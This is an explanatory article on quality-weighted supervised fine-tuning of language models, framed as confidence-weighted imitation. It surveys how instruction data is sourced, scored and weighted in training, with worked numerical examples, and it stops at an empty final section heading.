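# Quality-weighted supervised fine-tuning of language models as confidence-weighted imitation

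## What is quality-weighted fine-tuning, and in what sense is it imitation?

Quality-weighted fine-tuning is a way of training AI assistants in which some example answers count for more than others. Developers collect many prompts and answers, score each pair by how good they think it is, and train a language model so that higher-scoring pairs influence it more. Often they discard the low-scoring pairs entirely.

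A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions, because text containing one such question often continues with others.

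Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. Developers keep training the pretrained model, now on instruction data, meaning pairs of a prompt and an answer, and raise the probability of each answer given its prompt. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that product. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes it as a sum over tokens:

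loss(x, y) = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1 and the loss, the negative natural logarithm of that product, is 2.30. A training step that raises the middle token's probability to 0.5 raises the product to 0.2 and lowers the loss to 1.61. SFT repeats this over the whole dataset. The loss doesn't measure truth, tact or usefulness, so SFT trains the model to imitate a fluent falsehood in the instruction data just as it would a correct answer.

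### Who writes the answers

So a lot depends on where the answers come from, and they come from all over.

Some developers pay people to write or rank answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. OpenAI screened them partly on how well their rankings of answers agreed with its researchers' own. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, reports that 53% of the contractors were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States, and three quarters were under 35. Screening can be much lighter. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), researchers recruited online workers to write answers to 1,000 instructions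 and gave each worker 15 real questions and three test questions, one of which asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". Such questions screen out inattentive workers but do little to separate good essays from poor ones.

Data from volunteers costs less to collect but is messier. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a set of 161,443 messages in 35 languages written by more than 13,500 volunteers, who also supplied 461,292 quality ratings. Several volunteers could answer the same prompt, and others then ranked the replies. The organisers needed spam labels, moderators and a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them. A few power users wrote a large share of the data, and the organisers admit that some contributors may have used automated tools to write their entries.

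Public chat logs are another source, with prompts from real users and answers from whatever assistant they were talking to. *FineInstructions* (2026) counts 657,000 queries in WildChat and 559,000 in LMSys Chat, two such collections. The answers in old logs soon become outdated. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI built the instruction data for its open assistant from 2.15 million prompts, drawn from WildChat, OpenAssistant and many other sets, and replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

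Increasingly, though, developers use a stronger model to write the answers. Stanford's Alpaca was trained on examples distilled from GPT-3.5, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats as typical of a growing trend. Training sets have since become very large. The SFT mixture in *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, has 22.2 million examples. For one of its sets, 1.38 million questions and answers about the Arab countries, a single Google model, gemma-4-31B, wrote both the questions and the answers, then graded most of them on a five-point scale. The developers kept those that scored at least 4 on every criterion, after two models did further fact-checks.

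Many pools mix all these sources. The Polish project behind *PLLuM* (2025) fine-tuned on 77,574 instructions: 38,106 that people wrote or adapted, 33,789 that the team converted from older language-processing datasets, and 5,679 from models. The loss treats a label converted from a classification dataset the same as a thoughtful letter by a paid writer.

### Copying the average demonstrator

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it, without a reward signal that shows which actions were good. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which uses recorded pairs of a state (the situation) and an action (what the demonstrator did there) to train a model to predict the action from the state, just as a classifier is trained to predict a label.

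SFT is this procedure applied to text. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, so each answer in the data is a demonstration and whoever or whatever wrote it is the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues present the two as one algorithm, under the heading "SFT via Behavioral Cloning", and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines SFT in the same terms. Zeng and colleagues also show that minimising the loss on average over the data is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's distribution of answers to the model's. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they agree.

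Their derivation assumes a single expert, but real instruction data has thousands of authors, so the model moves towards a mixture of all their distributions. If 70% of the answers to some kind of question come from careful writers and 30% from careless ones, the target is 0.7 times the careful distribution plus 0.3 times the careless one. The model imitates the "average demonstrator" only in the sense that it moves towards this mixture. If it matched the target perfectly, it would give a careless answer three times in ten, rather than a slightly careless answer every time. A real model only approximates the target, because it has finite data and one set of parameters for every prompt. The loss on an answer grows without limit as its probability goes to zero, so the trained model has to keep some probability on everything its demonstrators did, including the careless answers. Zeng and colleagues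 call this mode-covering behaviour.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, states that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". On this account, imitation can teach a model what developers can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. Scoring the demonstrations brings some of that judgement into imitation, because developers can use the scores to change the mixture of demonstrations the model copies.

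An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. The team continued SFT on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba. The student's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The team conjectures that the student had already trained on better answers than these. They did not test this, but the result is a reason to be wary of scoring an answer by the reputation of its author. The same answers raised the average to 72.9 when the team paired each with one from a much weaker model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two, a comparison that plain imitation lacks.

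### Weights, and the parallel with confidence

Changing the mixture takes one extra number per example. Call it the weight, w, and multiply each example's loss by it:

total loss = w₁ · loss₁ + w₂ · loss₂ + … + w_N · loss_N

Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. A weight of 2 is equivalent to including the example twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and it is by far the most common in practice. AlpaGasus, an early filter, relied on grades from OpenAI's models. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) formalizes filtering as choosing, from a pool of N pairs, the subset of b pairs (b < N) that yields the best model after fine-tuning. Under this definition, a subset is judged by the resulting model, but in practice developers score each answer separately and hope that good answers will produce a good model.

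Researchers in imitation learning met the same problem with robots and simulated bodies. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) note that good demonstrations are rare even among professionals, as teams in the National Basketball Association lose the ball 14.3 times a game. They treat the recordings as a mixture of optimal and non-optimal behaviour and reweight each one by a confidence, the probability that it came from an optimal demonstrator. They argue that this saves effort because scoring a demonstration is easier than performing one. For example, a fan who could never play in the league can still tell a good play from a bad one. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) extend the mixture to range from optimal through random to malicious demonstrations.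 They warn that human confidence labels depend on the labeller's temperament, since a cautious person gives lower numbers than an optimist for the same performance.

| Imitation learning | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Answer |
| Demonstrator | Source of the answer: paid writer, volunteer, model |
| Policy (the learner's rule for acting) | The language model |
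| Confidence | Quality score |

The correspondence is close but imperfect. Both groups of researchers applied confidence weights to methods more elaborate than behavioural cloning. In these methods, the learner also acts in an environment and a second network compares its behaviour with the recordings. The reweighting step carries over to SFT, but their experimental results may not. The state also changes more predictably in language. Adding a token to a text always produces exactly that longer text, whereas a robot's small mistake can lead, through physics it cannot predict, to a state no demonstrator ever reached.

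Confidence and quality score match least well. A confidence is a probability, but a judge's 4 out of 5 becomes one only when someone chooses how to convert it. The basketball argument also holds for only some kinds of text. Recognising a good joke takes less skill than writing one, but checking an answer about drug dosages takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

### How quality overtook quantity

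LIMA, a 2023 model from Meta and several universities, did much to encourage interest in scoring instruction data. At the time, developers often fine-tuned on millions of examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Human annotators compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

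From this they argued for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a small amount of good data should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested whether quality matters in a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and the first scored half a point higher on a six-point scale. Making the filtered set up to sixteen times larger did not raise the score. Some of the half-point may reflect style rather than quality, because the filter removed answers for being short, very long or written in the first person, as well as for having few votes, and ChatGPT did the grading.

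Later work has only partly supported the claim. *PiKa* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 30,000 difficult examples, outperformed Meta's assistant version, which had trained on over 10 million, on two chat benchmarks. Critics of the hypothesis, among them Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert, pointed to the many tasks on which performance keeps rising with much more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what was in dispute by measuring how long a program must be to bring a given model to a given level on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, but bringing a model that had only been pretrained to its best performance took megabytes to gigabytes. Developers did not follow LIMA down to a thousand examples,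 as the millions in Olmo 3 and Jais 3 show, but they kept the idea that each example should be worth including.

Weighting examples by quality requires a standard, but Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) observe in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* that people in the field invoke "data quality" far more often than they define it. Suppose a pool contains the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" with three answers. A volunteer explains in two plain sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises as the loaf ages, and that this happens faster in the fridge. A model writes 300 words with neat headings, wrongly explaining that bread goes stale simply by drying out and that the fridge will keep it fresh. Somebody on a forum jokes, "Because you didn't eat it yesterday." Unweighted fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all three. A judge of accuracy would keep the volunteer's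 answer, a judge of thoroughness might well keep the model's, and the joke may be the only one that would teach an assistant to be funny, so the weight each answer should get depends on what the score is meant to measure.

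## How are the quality scores produced?

Scorers measure three different things. Some rate quality in the ordinary sense of whether the answer is correct, clear and complete. Others measure difficulty, or how hard it is for a model to produce that answer to that prompt. Others measure relevance, or how close an example is to a task the developer cares about. A flawless translation can be easy for the model and useless to someone building a maths tutor. Researchers often call all of these "quality". For instance, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for complexity, completeness and influence on a target task.

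### Asking a model for a grade

The simplest scorer is a language model with a grading prompt. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to score the 52,002 examples behind Alpaca. They sent it each example's instruction, any input text, and the answer, and asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, with the number on the first line and an explanation below it. They kept every example that scored 4.5 or more, which left 9,229, or 17.75%.

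They fine-tuned LLaMA on those 9,229 examples with Alpaca's own training recipe. Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter version with the original Alpaca on 160 prompts. The majority preferred the filtered model on 63 prompts and the original on 33, and the other 64 were ties. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the filtered model scored lower (46.1 against 47.9). These results date from 2023, and both the grader and the trained model were far weaker than today's, but the method is still used, for example in the grading behind Jais 3.

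The grading prompt puts the grade before any reasoning, so the explanation can only justify a grade already given. The grader also has no reference answer, so it can check facts only against its own knowledge. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger models write eloquent wrong answers that are harder to catch. Because each prompt contains only one example, the grader can't account for the balance of the whole set. The filter removed 88% of Alpaca's coding examples, compared with 82% of the pool overall, leaving only 85 coding examples. The model trained on the filtered data was no better at coding than the original, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this loss.

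Many examples also receive the same score. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 4.5 to 4, the number of surviving examples jumped from about 9,000 to about 39,000. ChatGPT had graded in half-point steps, so roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the pool, must have scored exactly 4, and their scores can't be used to rank them against each other. Claude 2, which they also tried as a grader, gave only whole points.

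*TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes inflated scores partly to the narrow scale and partly to grading each example alone. In its method, GPT-4o first tags every example with topics in its own words, which produced over 50,000 tags for Alpaca. *TACOS* merges these into fewer than 6,000 and clusters examples with related tags. GPT-4 then receives two examples from the same cluster in one prompt and gives each a score from 1 to 100, with written feedback. Because model judges tend to favour one position over the other, GPT-4 scores the pair again with the order swapped.

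To see which parts mattered, they removed one at a time, selected 1,000 examples with each version, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models. The full method beat the version that graded examples singly by 1,345 wins to 546, and the version with a 1-to-10 scale by 1,586 to 199. The narrow scale therefore did more harm than the lack of comparison. This makes sense when selecting only 1,000 of 52,000 examples, because if several thousand share the top grade, the choice among them is arbitrary. These margins deserve some caution, since GPT-4 both picked the data and judged the results, and a model trained on answers GPT-4 likes will probably write answers GPT-4 likes. Scores from different pairs also may not be comparable, because nothing in the prompts ensures that a 70 among cookery questions means the same as a 70 among geometry proofs.

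### Training a scorer

Grading a pool with a commercial model costs money for every example. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) instead bought grades for a small sample and trained their own models to predict them. Their system, DEITA, uses separate models to score the complexity of the prompt and the quality of the answer.

The complexity labels came from 2,000 Alpaca examples. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt five times, adding constraints, specifics or reasoning steps each time, which gave six versions including the original. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six in a single request, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters learned to predict the scores from the prompt alone. For the quality labels, the prompt stayed fixed and ChatGPT improved the answer five times, following requests for more helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. A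 second LLaMA model learned to predict the quality labels from the prompt and answer together.

Grading the versions side by side makes their scores differ more. For example, three successively more demanding rewrites of a prompt asking for a restaurant rating each got an 8 when ChatGPT graded them alone, but got 3, 4 and 5 side by side. Another example from the same appendix shows a flaw in the labels the quality scorer learned from. A user wants the title of a book about a political movement of the 1940s. A one-sentence answer that simply gives a title scored 2, while a later version that praises the book for a paragraph and drops the first half of the title scored 5. The labels reflect what ChatGPT counted as an improvement, so a model that predicts them well will also reproduce ChatGPT's mistakes.

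Liu and colleagues multiply the two scores, which favors hard prompts. A perfect answer to a simple question, with a complexity of 1 and a quality of 6, gets 6, while a middling answer to a complex one, with 4 and 4, gets 16. By this method, the volunteer's plain explanation of stale bread would score low however good it was. For conversations with several turns, they add up the scores of each turn, so a long conversation tends to score higher simply because it is long.

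A reward model is another trained scorer, and developers often already have one. They train it on preferences between answers, mostly to score new answers during reinforcement learning, but it can also score prompt-answer pairs already in a dataset. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) uses a reward model this way, along with a difficulty rating from GPT-4o, to split instruction data into better and worse parts.

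There is a catch in using these numbers on a mixed pool. In the usual training method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same probability, 0.88, as rewards of 13 and 11. Both answers in a training comparison normally reply to the same prompt, so training determines how rewards differ within a prompt but not how they compare across prompts. A single cut-off for all the data can therefore remove whole kinds of prompt when the developer meant to remove bad answers. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately would avoid this, but most instruction data has only one answer per prompt.

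### Reading a score from the model's own probabilities

Self-scores need no outside judge. The best known is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced. The obvious measure of difficulty is the loss on an answer given its prompt, but that number is also high for any answer full of rare words. So they divide it by the loss on the same answer with the prompt removed:

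IFD(x, y) = loss(y given x) / loss(y alone)

The three-token answer from the previous section had a loss of 2.30. If the model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 without the prompt, their product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. The IFD is then 2.30 / 4.61, or about 0.5, which means the prompt halves the loss.

An IFD above 1 means that the prompt made the answer harder to predict. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt and answer don't belong together, and discard the example. They keep the highest-scoring examples among the rest, reasoning that the model can already follow instructions with low scores and has little to learn from them. Before scoring, they train the model for one pass on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, to give it some basic experience of instructions. When they kept the lowest-scoring examples instead, the resulting models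 did worse than with any other selection method they tried, so the score carries some information.

An IFD score doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If a model wrongly expects bread to go stale by drying out, the correct explanation, which involves starch, will tend to get a high score, and selecting it is a good idea. If the model already knows the correct explanation, the false one may get the high score, and the same rule then selects a falsehood. Li and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a valuable example, but *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* treats it as a hint that the instruction is "either ambiguous or unhelpful". An answer that barely responds to its prompt scores just under 1, which puts it at the top of the list.

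There are also two formulas in circulation under the one name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, a follow-up by much the same team, divide perplexities rather than losses. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so dividing perplexities amounts to subtracting losses. Both versions put the cut-off at 1, but they can rank examples differently:

| Average loss per token | IFD from losses | IFD from perplexities |
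|---|---|---|
| 0.5 with the prompt, 1.0 without | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2.0 with the prompt, 3.0 without | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The second example is harder under the first formula but easier under the second, so anyone comparing "IFD" results has to check which formula produced them.

In the follow-up, Li and colleagues tested whether a tiny model could do the scoring for a large one. They compared GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with LLaMA2-7B on three datasets. The two models' IFD rankings had correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. Li and colleagues interpreted this as strong agreement, and scoring with GPT-2 is about 20 times faster. The models agreed much less on the highest-ranked examples, which are the ones selected. Their top 5% overlapped by only 24% to 42%, so most of the examples selected with GPT-2 would not have been selected with LLaMA2-7B,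 although the overlap was far above the 5% expected by chance.

Researchers still use the score. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), on data for generating Verilog, a language that describes electronic circuits, drops the ranking and keeps every example with an IFD below 1, so there is no threshold to tune. This rule removes little beyond mismatched pairs, because a prompt nearly always makes the response at least slightly easier to predict.

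Fu and colleagues designed T-SHIRT to repair two weaknesses of IFD. One is that many tokens owe nothing to the prompt. Once an answer contains "famous scientist" and then "Albert", the next word will be "Einstein" whatever the question was. For each token they compute the difference the prompt makes:

Δ = log p(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens) − log p(token, given the earlier tokens only)

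The perplexity version of IFD is e raised to minus the average Δ. If every token had a Δ of 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99, close to the highest score an example can have without being discarded, even though the prompt had almost no effect on any token. In a dataset of GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's instructions, Δ was within 0.01 of zero for about 22% of tokens with GPT-2 as the scoring model, and for about 28% with two much larger models. T-SHIRT ranks all tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of Δ, keeps the top 50% or 75%, and computes the score from those alone.

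IFD is also unstable. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an Alpaca prompt asking for the average of four integers, the IFD fell sharply, though the task was identical. To reduce this sensitivity, they make 30 copies of each example, add a little random noise to the numerical representation of each copy, and score them all. They shortlist twice as many examples as they intend to keep, choosing those whose copies have the highest average score, and then keep the half whose scores vary least. Keeping the most variable half instead lowered the average result on six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.9 points. Compared with plain IFD, though, T-SHIRT gained only 0.9 points for one model and 0.4 for another. It measures difficulty more steadily, but a false answer can still have a stable score.

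*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also asks for a grade, but computes the score from the probabilities of the grade tokens. It prompts a pretrained model to rate an example from 1 to 5 and rescales the next-token probabilities of the five digits to sum to 1. It then multiplies the most likely digit by the average gap between that digit's probability and the other four. If the digit 4 has probability 0.7 and the other digits share the remaining 0.3, the average gap is 0.625 and the score is 2.5. If its probability is only 0.4, the gap is 0.25 and the score is 1.

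This adjustment separates examples that would otherwise tie, but it mixes the grade with the model's certainty about it. A 2 with a probability of 0.9 scores 1.75, while a 5 with a probability of 0.4 scores 1.25, so a confident poor rating can outrank a less confident excellent one. Liu and colleagues soften this problem in two steps. They repeat the rating with five differently worded prompts and divide the average score by a penalty that grows with the spread. Then they combine the scores of several models, weighted by size. With Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest gets 78% of the weight. SelectIT is cheap because the model doesn't generate any text. To select the top 20% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, they estimated a cost of $27 for SelectIT, $52 for grading by ChatGPT and $2,872 for grading by GPT-4.

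More recent self-scores make use of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, find the most similar other example in the pool, place it in the prompt as a solved model answer, and measure how the loss changes:

score = loss with the similar example in the prompt − loss without it

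Jiang and colleagues select the examples with the highest scores. They argue that if seeing a similar solved example makes the model do worse, the model lacks the underlying ability and needs training on this kind of task. But the score is also high when the pool contains no truly similar example and the one shown is a distraction. Jiang and colleagues welcome this because it favours unusual examples, but it also means that a high score doesn't distinguish a weakness in the model from an oddity in the data.

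Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead score an example by how much it helps with others. For each candidate, they gather related but varied prompts, using DEITA's complexity scorer to pick the most complex from each group. They then measure how far each one's IFD falls when the candidate is included in the prompt, giving more weight to drops on more distant prompts. They also compared the IFD ranking with an unweighted version of their own. The hardest examples were mostly not the most helpful ones to show, since the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 10.1% of their examples on one dataset and 14.4% on another. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%. The abstract describes the relationship as negative, but the correlations reported over the full rankings are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26.

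### Closeness to a target task

Influence scores are computed relative to a sample of the task the developer wants the model to perform. In LESS, a method Xia and colleagues describe and retest, the developer first fine-tunes the model briefly on a small part of the pool. Each example then has a gradient, the direction in which a training step on it would move the model's parameters. LESS compresses these gradients and computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's gradient and that of the target sample, weighted by the learning rate and summed over several stages of the brief training. An example scores high if training on it would move the model in the same direction as training on the target task. The score does not measure whether the answer is good, so a wrong solution to an algebra problem may score higher against a set of algebra targets than a well-written letter of condolence.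 Changing the target changes every score, even if the data stay the same.

The table compares these scorers. The dollar and hour figures are for running them on roughly 52,000 examples. Liu and colleagues estimated the dollar figures in 2024, and the hours come from Fu and colleagues, who used a single graphics processor.

| Scorer | What it measures | Cost | Does it depend on the model being trained? |
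|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Quality, by the judge's standards | $52 with ChatGPT, $2,872 with GPT-4; more for scoring in pairs | No |
| DEITA's scorers | Complexity of the prompt and quality of the answer, as ChatGPT graded them | 1.9 hours, plus labelling and training the scorers | No |
| Reward model | Predicted preference between answers to the same prompt | One pass over each example, once the reward model exists | No |
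| IFD | Difficulty: how little the prompt helps | 0.2 hours with GPT-2 | Yes in the original; a stand-in such as GPT-2 picks many different examples |
| T-SHIRT | Difficulty on informative tokens, and its stability | 0.7 hours with GPT-2 | No, when GPT-2 does the scoring |
| SelectIT | Quality as pretrained models grade it, mixed with their certainty | $27 | Partly: the scorers can include the model itself |
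| In-context scores | Weak spots in the model, or usefulness as an example to others | Several passes over each example | Yes |
| Influence scores | Relevance to a chosen task | A short training run, then a gradient for every example | Yes, and on the chosen task |

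## How do the scores enter training?

With a cut-off, the developer keeps every example above a chosen score and trains on them as usual. This fixes the minimum score, but the size of the training set then depends on how many examples pass. For AlpaGasus, lowering the cut-off by half a point quadrupled the data.

A top-k rule fixes how much data to keep and lets the score cutoff vary. The developer sets a selection budget, counted in examples or tokens, and takes the highest-scoring examples until it is used up. When scores are tied at the cutoff, file order or a random draw has to decide which examples to keep. With a budget of 20,000 examples, AlpaGasus would have taken more than half of them this way, from the examples tied at 4. The unit of the budget also matters, since a million tokens covers 2,500 answers of 400 tokens or 20,000 answers of 50.

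Both rules give the lowest-scoring selected example the same weight as the highest-scoring one, and give no weight to examples that just miss selection.

### Multiplying the loss

Graded weights remove that cliff. Written out in full, the weighted loss for a batch of examples is

L = (1/Z) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σₜ − log p(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where i runs over the examples, t runs over the tokens of answer i, and Z is a divisor, such as the number of answer tokens in the batch. The choice of Z matters a little. If Z ignores the weights, a batch made up entirely of examples with weight 0.5 produces half the loss it otherwise would. If Z includes them, that batch counts as much as a batch of top-rated examples, and the weights only matter where a batch mixes good and bad.

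Drawing examples in proportion to their weights has the same effect, on average, as weighting the loss. In 3,000 draws from a pair with weights 1 and 0.5, about 2,000 will be of the first example and 1,000 of the second, so the first has about twice the influence on the model, as it would in the weighted loss. Sampling saves computation, because weighting requires a full training pass on an example even if its weight is 0.1. But sampling is noisier, because the model trains on a random selection of the low-weight examples.

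The Polish Bielik models, built by the open-science project SpeakLeash and the computing centre ACK Cyfronet AGH, are a rare documented case of graded weights in a released assistant. For *Bielik 7B v0.1*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024) had 2.3 million instructions of uneven quality and wanted to keep them all. They gave a weight of 1.0 to dialogues that annotators wrote by hand and to two public English datasets. Examples they generated from articles got 0.7 if people had checked and corrected them and 0.5 if not. The weights express trust in a source, since no judge scored the individual answers. A careless entry in one of the English datasets, which supplied half of the data, therefore counts twice as much as a flawless generated answer that nobody checked.

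In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to over 20 million instructions for the next version, with weights above 0 and up to 1. They argue that it lets lower-quality examples contribute without dominating. Neither evaluation tests this, because both compare the finished model with other models and not with a copy trained on equal weights. In *Bielik 11B v3*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) do not list the weighted loss among the fine-tuning techniques for the following generation, which again trained on 20 million instructions.

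Like the formula above, Bielik's sums the loss over an answer's tokens, so length acts as an implicit second weight. If the average loss per token is the same for both answers, a poor answer of 400 tokens with weight 0.5 contributes four times as much to the batch loss as a good answer of 50 tokens with weight 1.

| How the loss treats length | Poor answer, 400 tokens, weight 0.5 | Good answer, 50 tokens, weight 1 | Which counts more |
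|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 0.5 × 400 = 200 | 1 × 50 = 50 | The poor answer, four times as much |
| Averaged over each answer's tokens | 0.5 | 1 | The good answer, twice as much |

Dividing the batch's loss by its total number of tokens shrinks both answers' contributions equally, so their relative weight stays the same. Bielik's published weights for the 7B model span only a factor of two, so under a summed loss any unchecked answer more than twice as long as a hand-written one outweighs it. To account for length, Ociepa and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by the square root of the ratio of the batch's token count to a baseline. This makes steps on long batches bigger, but it can't change the balance between a long and a short answer within one batch.

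Averaging over each answer's tokens also causes a problem. It is equivalent to using the summed loss with a weight of w/n, where n is the answer's length, so each token of the 50-token answer counts 16 times as much as each token of the 400-token one. A developer who sets weights of 1.0 and 0.5 without checking how the code handles length doesn't know which answers they have favoured. The problem gets worse if the scores favour long answers.

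Weights can also come from sources other than a quality score. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) splits the data into groups and learns a weight for each, adjusting the weights until a model fine-tuned on the mixture has a low loss on separate validation examples. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026), the weight depends on how often the model already answers a prompt correctly, and it falls to zero when every sampled attempt is right. A prompt the model still sometimes fails can therefore get zero weight. For example, a model that fails a prompt one time in ten will get eight attempts out of eight right 43% of the time.

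Other methods weight individual tokens. According to *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, so the least likely tokens get the least weight. This suppresses noise, but in biomedical text it also suppresses rare gene names and mutations. The paper proposes comparing each token with its neighbours, so that an unlikely token loses weight in an easy passage but keeps it in a passage that is hard throughout.

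### Several answers to one prompt

Scores are easier to compare between answers to the same prompt, and a model that writes training data can write as many answers to each prompt as the developer will pay for. Best-of-n selection samples n answers, scores them and trains on the highest-scoring one. It works well when answers are easy to check. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time has about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight independent attempts.

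Best-of-n discards everything but the winner. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, kept all the answers and weighted them (SLMs are small language models). Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher, wrote eight answers to each prompt. A set of fixed rules then rewarded correct answers, especially short ones, penalised long wrong ones and gave a bonus for the right format. Padarha turned the eight rewards into weights in two steps:

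Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

wⱼ = e^(Aⱼ/τ) / (e^(A₁/τ) + … + e^(A₈/τ))

The second step is a softmax, which produces positive weights that sum to 1. A lower temperature τ concentrates more of the weight on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose two correct answers earn a reward of 2.5 and six wrong ones earn 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so A is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. With τ = 1, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.385 and each wrong one gets 0.038, so the six wrong answers together receive 23% of the weight. With τ = 0.5, their share falls to 3%. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n.

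Dividing by the standard deviation in the first step also erases the size of the score differences, so eight correct answers, two of them slightly shorter, can get exactly the same spread of weights as two correct and six wrong answers.

Padarha trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way and compared it with the same model trained on the best of the eight answers:

| Test | Trained on the best of eight | Trained on all eight, weighted |
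|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 72.85% | 91.52% |
| OPEN-S1, harder maths | 14.68% | 22.77% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 30.07% | 23.57% |

The gain in maths is large, and on GSM8K the student beat its teacher's score of 88.58%. But the weights may explain little of the gain. The weighted student was also trained on eight answers per prompt, while the student it was compared with was trained on one, and its loss included an added penalty for giving high probability to wrong answers. Padarha made all these changes at once, so the table can't show which one helped in maths or which one hurt on MMLU-Pro.

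### Do graded weights beat a cut-off?

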